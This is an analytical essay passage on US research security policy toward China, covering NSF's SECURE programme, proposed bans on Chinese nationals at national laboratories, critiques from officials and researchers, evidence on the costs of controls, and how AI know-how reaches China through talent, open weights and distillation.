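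The NSF is moving from disclosure towards prohibition. From the 2027 fiscal year, it intends to bar grant-holders from using its money to work with organisations on the government's restricted lists. It has also tightened access to the computing resources it funds. Puglisi wants those who exploit open collaboration to face consequences, and the NSF has suspended 72 awards and terminated 20 after referrals from its inspector general. Such referrals can also involve ordinary misuse of funds, so it is unclear from the totals how many cases involved foreign governments.

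SECURE, a five-year, $67 million programme that the NSF funds, is the closest equivalent to Puglisi's national centre. The University of Washington leads a centre for training and advice, and Texas A&M University leads SECURE Analytics, which builds tools for checking partners. At the Hoover Institution, Glenn Tiffert leads a team that works on data and tools for both, drawing on publications, patents, corporate records and policy documents. Condoleezza Rice, Hoover's director, chairs the advisory board for SECURE Analytics, according to the institution. As Puglisi proposed, the programme gives researchers unclassified information, while government officials keep the classified material, according to Science|Business' *US moves forward with plan for national research security centre*.

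Puglisi praised SECURE Analytics in 2025 but said existing efforts were too small. She has held posts at two of the participants, Hoover and Texas A&M. The programme has been slow. Its main tools were still in testing in December 2025, and in July 2026 Keiser said the first version of ARGUS, its software for vetting partners, was due later that month.

The programme's choice of universities has caused a dispute. In March 2026 John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026), asked the NSF to pause the funding, investigate the universities and turn SECURE into a national research security centre. He listed papers that staff at Washington and Texas A&M had written with Chinese institutions linked to the military. Some of his examples are serious, such as work on AI for autonomous vehicles with the Beijing Institute of Technology, one of seven universities with close military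 ties. Weaker examples include a paper he describes as "ceramic composite research", which is about a dental material, judging by its title, and a paper with China's National University of Defense Technology on the routes that truck drivers choose. A joint paper also does not show that anyone passed on protected knowledge. But it is awkward for universities to advise others when they have not settled which partners to avoid.

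Puglisi's other proposals have advanced less. The NSF says it is discussing common frameworks with other governments, including those of the G7, but that is far from a binding agreement with a fast lane. Neither Ison nor Keiser described any rule that makes access to American facilities depend on reciprocity. The evidence on domestic talent is mixed. Keiser said that the NSF's graduate fellowship programme, which focuses on citizens and permanent residents, had funded its largest class ever. But according to the *Transcript of Ranking Member Khanna's Opening Statement* (2026), federal funding cuts had reduced admissions to doctoral programmes by 15%.

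The NSF also has fewer people to do the vetting. Keiser told the House committee in July 2026 that her research security office had shrunk from ten people at the end of 2024 to five, according to the Select Committee Democrats (2026). McKenzie's *Agencies Report on Research Security Progress* (2025) says that in December 2025 she put the earlier number at seven and the current one at four. The legal minimum is five. Officials at that December hearing said the administration's cuts had not hindered their research security work. But Khanna, the committee's senior Democrat, said the president had proposed cutting the office's budget by 26% and limiting the overhead payments that universities use for their own security work. Keiser expects the NSF to extend its security reviews of grant proposals to more critical fields from late in the 2027 fiscal year, "as resources permit".

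## Where others disagree, and what the evidence shows

Puglisi wants officials to judge each visitor and collaboration separately. Some people who share her view of the threat think this is too lenient for the national laboratories. Others think research security already covers too many people and too little of the technology that matters.

### A ban with waivers

Paul Dabbar told the February 2025 hearing that the laboratories should admit citizens of adversary countries only with a waiver. As under secretary he had required senior approval for dealings with China, but he believed the department had since let laboratories make many of these decisions themselves. He had heard that any employee could recommend a visitor, so a Chinese employee might bring in a group from China. He wants the under secretaries to make every such decision and Congress to see a list of the waivers. He does not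 object to foreign-born scientists in general, and called it excellent that four laboratory directors in his time were naturalised citizens, from countries such as Britain, Canada and Germany.

Senator Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, wants a similar ban and thinks vetting cannot replace it. In a letter his office published in *Cotton, Senators to Wright* (2026), he argued that the department's counterintelligence staff cannot keep up with the number of Chinese applicants, that China hides its scientists' ties to the Communist Party, and that Beijing can compel even scientists without such ties to hand over what they learned. He and ten other senators asked the department to keep Chinese nationals out of every laboratory, above all to protect the Genesis Mission, a programme President Trump launched in November 2025 to use the laboratories for AI research.

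The Intelligence Committee approved a ban for all the laboratories by 17 votes to 0 in 2024, but the energy committee's chairman at the time opposed it, and Congress has so far passed only a narrower ban for nuclear weapons sites. Cotton and Senator Mike Lee tried again in March 2025 with the GATE Act. Democrats on the energy committee were blocking it in June 2026, according to *Lee, Cotton Sound Alarm on Chinese Thieves in American Labs* (2026), from Lee's office. Representative Pat Harrigan introduced a House version on 13 August, according to AIP's *Guarding American Technology from Exploitation Act of 2026* (2026).

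The House bill would bar citizens of China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba from all 17 laboratories and revoke existing access, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Congress Moves To Prohibit Foreign Adversaries From Accessing Sensitive US National Labs* (2026). The energy secretary could grant a waiver after finding that the benefits outweigh the risks, and would have to tell Congress within 30 days.

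Puglisi wasn't asked about a ban at the 2025 hearing, and she took no position on it there or in her written statement. Her argument that Chinese law can compel any citizen to share information supports Cotton's position, but her warning against "closing our doors" does not. The Energy Department prefers selective controls. Ison told the House committee in July 2026 that controls should focus on the areas of highest risk, because blanket prohibitions could harm American science.

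### Strict controls on fewer subjects

Geraldine Richmond, an under secretary in the Biden administration, agrees that the threat from China has grown. She told the hearing that she had received a letter offering her $40,000 for an hour's work in China. She lists AI, high-performance computing, quantum technology, biotechnology, accelerators and batteries among the very high-risk fields, and supports the department's risk matrix, which sets controls by topic. But she fears Congress will also restrict "truly open science", by which she means work that scientists will publish together anyway.

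Puglisi's line is hard to draw in AI, where a new method for training models may be both high-risk and headed for publication in a journal. Even then, she points out, the paper will leave out know-how that a visitor could take home. Richmond's approach therefore needs a matrix with categories narrower than "AI", so that it can separate, for example, a general training method from a model of a weapons material.

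Cole Donovan, who worked on research security at the White House science office, would change the system more. In *Protecting America’s S&T Ecosystem* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), he argues that NSPM-33 protects the government's money but not the ideas it pays for. If an agency refuses a scientist a grant to develop a new sensor because of the scientist's Chinese ties, the scientist still has the idea and now has a reason to take it to a Chinese funder.

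Donovan would instead ask whether the research itself could damage national security, and classify it if so. The National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) cannot classify research themselves, because none of their officials has the authority to classify new information. He has been told that they almost never get another agency to review research for them. He would give the heads of such agencies the authority to classify and apply the definition of basic research more strictly.

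Donovan would also shift effort from university faculty to companies, which produce most sensitive technology. He mainly proposes contracts in which the government helps pay for security and the company accepts stricter rules. These would cover firms that the disclosure rules leave out, but only if the firms want a contract. He acknowledges that some will refuse, and that the alternatives, such as tighter export controls, would cause American companies to lose business.

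His deepest disagreement with Puglisi is over unclassified research. She wants to protect some of it, while he calls it incoherent to keep information both open and out of China's reach. He is right about published results, but a laboratory can publish a finding without releasing its raw data or failed trials, so it does not have to choose between complete openness and classification.

### Nationality or conduct

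The Washington Free Beacon traces Cotton's figures to the Senate Intelligence Committee, which counted about 8,000 Chinese and Russian scientists among 40,000 foreign ones. The committee's count covered people granted access to "the premises, information, or technology" of the laboratories in fiscal year 2023, so some of them may have worked remotely and never entered a laboratory.

Later figures cover Chinese nationals alone. Cotton's January 2026 letter gives about 3,200 approvals for the 2024 fiscal year, excluding permanent residents. For 2025, the letter from Lee and Cotton lists about 1,900 short visits, 1,300 long research assignments, 2,100 employees, and more than 5,000 uses of the laboratories' shared research facilities, in person or remotely. The Free Beacon reports 28,028 Chinese nationals between September 2021 and August 2024, but it also describes the same data as "trips",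 so the figure may count some people more than once.

These numbers show how much vetting the department has to do, but not how much technology it loses. A student who measures a crystal for two days and a researcher who spends a year on a supercomputer each count once.

Richmond quoted stay rates for Chinese graduates of 88% after five years and 81% after ten when Senator Bill Cassidy asked about naturalised citizens who might still pose a security risk. She gave no source and did not say which degrees the figures cover. The figures are also weak evidence about people who visit a laboratory briefly, many of whom presumably have jobs in China to return to.

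Some Chinese scientists also come to America to escape the system Puglisi describes. In ChinaFile's *Can the U.S. Find a Balance between Scientific Openness and Security?* (2025), Yaqiu Wang lists their complaints about research at home, including censorship, corruption in awarding grants and compulsory classes on "Xi Jinping Thought". A rule based on nationality would exclude them along with the people Beijing sends.

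A ban on Chinese citizens would also miss people of other nationalities. Richmond told the hearing that some American scientists had gone to China because they needed the money. The ban would not have stopped them, but a rule against undisclosed foreign contracts might have.

The best argument for using nationality is that officials often cannot see a person's conduct, and a clean record does not rule out pressure later. But this argument has no obvious limit. It also applies to permanent residents, whose relatives in China are as exposed to pressure as anyone else's. Cotton told the hearing that he was not talking about permanent residents, but his letter a year later mentioned that they might account for thousands more Chinese citizens in the laboratories.

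The most serious harm described at the hearing involved people China had recruited. Lee said former Energy Department researchers were helping China develop hypersonic missiles, earth-penetrating warheads and submarines, and he blamed talent programmes. The department has prohibited its laboratory staff from joining such programmes since 2019. These cases support a nationality ban only if that prohibition has failed, or if China can recruit people just as easily after they leave the laboratories.

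The ban at the nuclear weapons laboratories might in time provide better evidence. So far Ison has reported the three waivers, but not how many people lost access, where they went, which projects suffered or whether attempts to obtain information had fallen. Richmond had told the hearing that the laboratories might have to dismiss close to a thousand people, and she worried that adversaries would recruit them. She was unsure of the figure, and it is not entirely clear that she meant the ban.

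The department could settle much of this from its own files. For each confirmed loss of technology in the past ten years, it could record the person's citizenship, the length and purpose of their stay, and whether they had concealed a contract or another tie. If most of these people had concealed ties, better checks on conduct would probably prevent more harm than a ban. If most had clean records and came under pressure later, Cotton would have the stronger case. The department would also need to count visitors who caused no loss, since a few cases among thousands of people may not justify excluding all of them. It could publish the totals without naming anyone.

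### What controls cost

The Justice Department's China Initiative, which began in November 2018, is the usual example of controls that went wrong. It was meant to fight economic espionage, but many of its cases against academics concerned undisclosed ties to China rather than theft. In January 2021 prosecutors charged Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, for allegedly omitting ties to China from an application for Energy Department funding. They dropped the case a year later, after learning more from the Energy Department about whether the omissions had mattered to its decision. The Justice Department ended the initiative in February 2022. Matt Olsen, the assistant attorney general responsible, said it had created a harmful perception that prosecutors applied a lower standard to people with ties to China.

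Puglisi replies that there can be a problem even when there is nothing to prosecute, which follows from her view that much of the transfer is legal. But failed prosecutions are not evidence of hidden transfer, so anyone who believes it is happening needs other evidence.

Universities and agencies can also punish researchers without going to court. Donovan reports that 119 scientists lost their jobs, almost half of those the NIH investigated over foreign interference. He contrasts them with researchers who returned to their laboratories after misconduct cases, and argues that faking data damages science more than omitting an affiliation. Some of the 119 may have deceived the NIH about large foreign grants, so the number does not show how many of the dismissals were unjust.

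Ruixue Jia, Margaret Roberts, Ye Wang and Eddie Yang (2024) measured the wider effect of these investigations in *The Impact of US–China Tensions on US Science*. They tracked the publications of more than 113,000 American scientists from 2010 to 2021, comparing those who had worked with colleagues in China with those who had worked with colleagues in other countries, before and after the investigations began in 2018. The first group's output fell relative to the second's, especially when the study accounted for citations. The comparison is useful because both groups had foreign partners. But the last two years of the data overlap with the pandemic, which may have disrupted work with China more than work with other countries.

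Fear may also lead scientists to leave. For *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin in tenured or tenure-track jobs at American universities, and 61% said they had thought about leaving the country. Thinking about leaving is much easier than doing it, and worried scientists may have been more likely to answer. But Xie's team also traced affiliations in published papers and found a steady rise in the number moving back to China. Better pay and laboratories there probably explain part of the rise.

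The number of papers with both American and Chinese authors has also fallen, by about 20% in recent years, according to a Quincy Institute paper by Simon and Wagner (2025). The sharpest falls were in the most sensitive areas of engineering. Simon and Wagner see this as a loss of access to a country that now leads in much of science. Puglisi could answer that the controls are meant to reduce joint papers in sensitive engineering. A count of papers cannot settle the disagreement, because it does not show which side was learning more.

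Donovan thinks the United States was often the side with more to learn. He cites an Australian study in which Chinese institutions lead in 57 of 64 critical technologies, and he notes that American fusion companies need test facilities that exist only abroad. He also fears that some rules would let China decide which projects Americans may join. He argues that under the proposed SAFE Research Act, a single Chinese scientist could force federally funded Americans to leave a large international project by joining it.

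Physical security is the easiest cost to measure. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the government, used figures from the University of Oklahoma to estimate that a research programme with a budget of $1–3 million a year might need another $1–3 million for access controls. Donovan quotes this estimate as a warning against extending controls to basic research. The estimate covers secure buildings and security staff but not disclosure forms, which cost far less. Donovan's proposal to classify more research would require such buildings, so it would save money only if agencies classified very little.

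The harm from restricting collaboration could soon grow. In August 2026 the Chinese state newspaper Global Times relayed a Washington Post report on a White House budget office rule due to take effect in December (*Proposed US rule barring China science collaboration sparks outcry from US scientists*, 2026). A 2011 law stops scientists from using NASA money for bilateral work with China, and the rule would in effect extend that ban to all federal science funding. The Post analysed 50,000 of the nearly half a million public comments and found that about 88% were negative, though people who object to a rule are the most likely to comment. The rule would leave little room for the case-by-case judgement that Puglisi recommends.

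Nobody has good evidence on what happens to the people the system turns away. Donovan's main example is Qian Xuesen, a co-founder of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory who built China's missile programme after the United States deported him in the 1950s. It is a striking case, but a single one from 70 years ago. The funding agencies could compare scientists they refuse on security grounds with similar scientists they accept, recording where each group works and who pays them five years later. If the refused scientists moved to China much more often than the accepted ones, Donovan would be right that refusal can cause the transfer it is meant to prevent.

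### How AI knowledge reaches China

Cotton claims in his letter that China is America's main competitor in AI "only because it has stolen American intellectual property and technologies".

The backgrounds of researchers at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, are hard to reconcile with the word "only". In the Hoover Institution study *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston (2025) traced the careers of about 200 people who wrote the company's five main papers. More than half had never studied or worked outside China. About a quarter had spent time at an American institution, and most of those had returned to China.

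Visa rules and laboratory bans could not have affected the researchers who never left China. The quarter with American experience fit Puglisi's account better, but the study cannot show what they brought home. One of them may have learned an unpublished method that saved the company months, or only what is in textbooks. The researchers who stayed in China could also read American papers. Donovan notes that AI can now combine published findings faster than a team of research assistants, which makes open literature more useful to all its readers, including those in China.

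Chinese companies can also learn from American models without contact with American scientists. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. A company might send a million math and programming questions to a rival's chatbot, keep the best answers, and train its own model to produce similar ones. It would get some of the rival's abilities without seeing its code or weights.

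OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of DeepSeek doing this with its models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. OpenAI and Anthropic have a commercial interest in these accusations, but they also have account records that outsiders don't. If they are right, a good deal of capability leaks through products sold to the public. Neither Puglisi's review questions nor Cotton's ban would stop this, so the companies would have to detect the accounts themselves.

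Chinese developers also give some of their work away. In January 2025 DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model, under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them, with a paper on how it had trained the model to reason. Alibaba and Moonshot AI have also released the weights of strong models. American companies and universities can build on these models, so China contributes to open AI research as well as benefiting from it.

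This does not fully answer Puglisi's complaint about reciprocity, which concerns access to data, institutes and people. DeepSeek released R1's weights, which are a finished product, but not the data it trained the model on, and a paper leaves out most of what a team learned from its failures. By the standard she applies to American laboratories, the company has shared its results but kept much of the know-how.

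To find out how much open research contributes, researchers would have to trace the methods in leading Chinese models to their origins. Many will come from published papers, which people can use without visiting the laboratory that wrote them, and some will be Chinese inventions. Puglisi is concerned with methods that were known only inside an American laboratory when a Chinese team began to use them. For those methods, investigators could check whether anyone had moved between the two groups before the Chinese team began using them. For distillation, the American companies could let independent researchers examine their account records and test how much a model improves when trained on the number of answers those records show.
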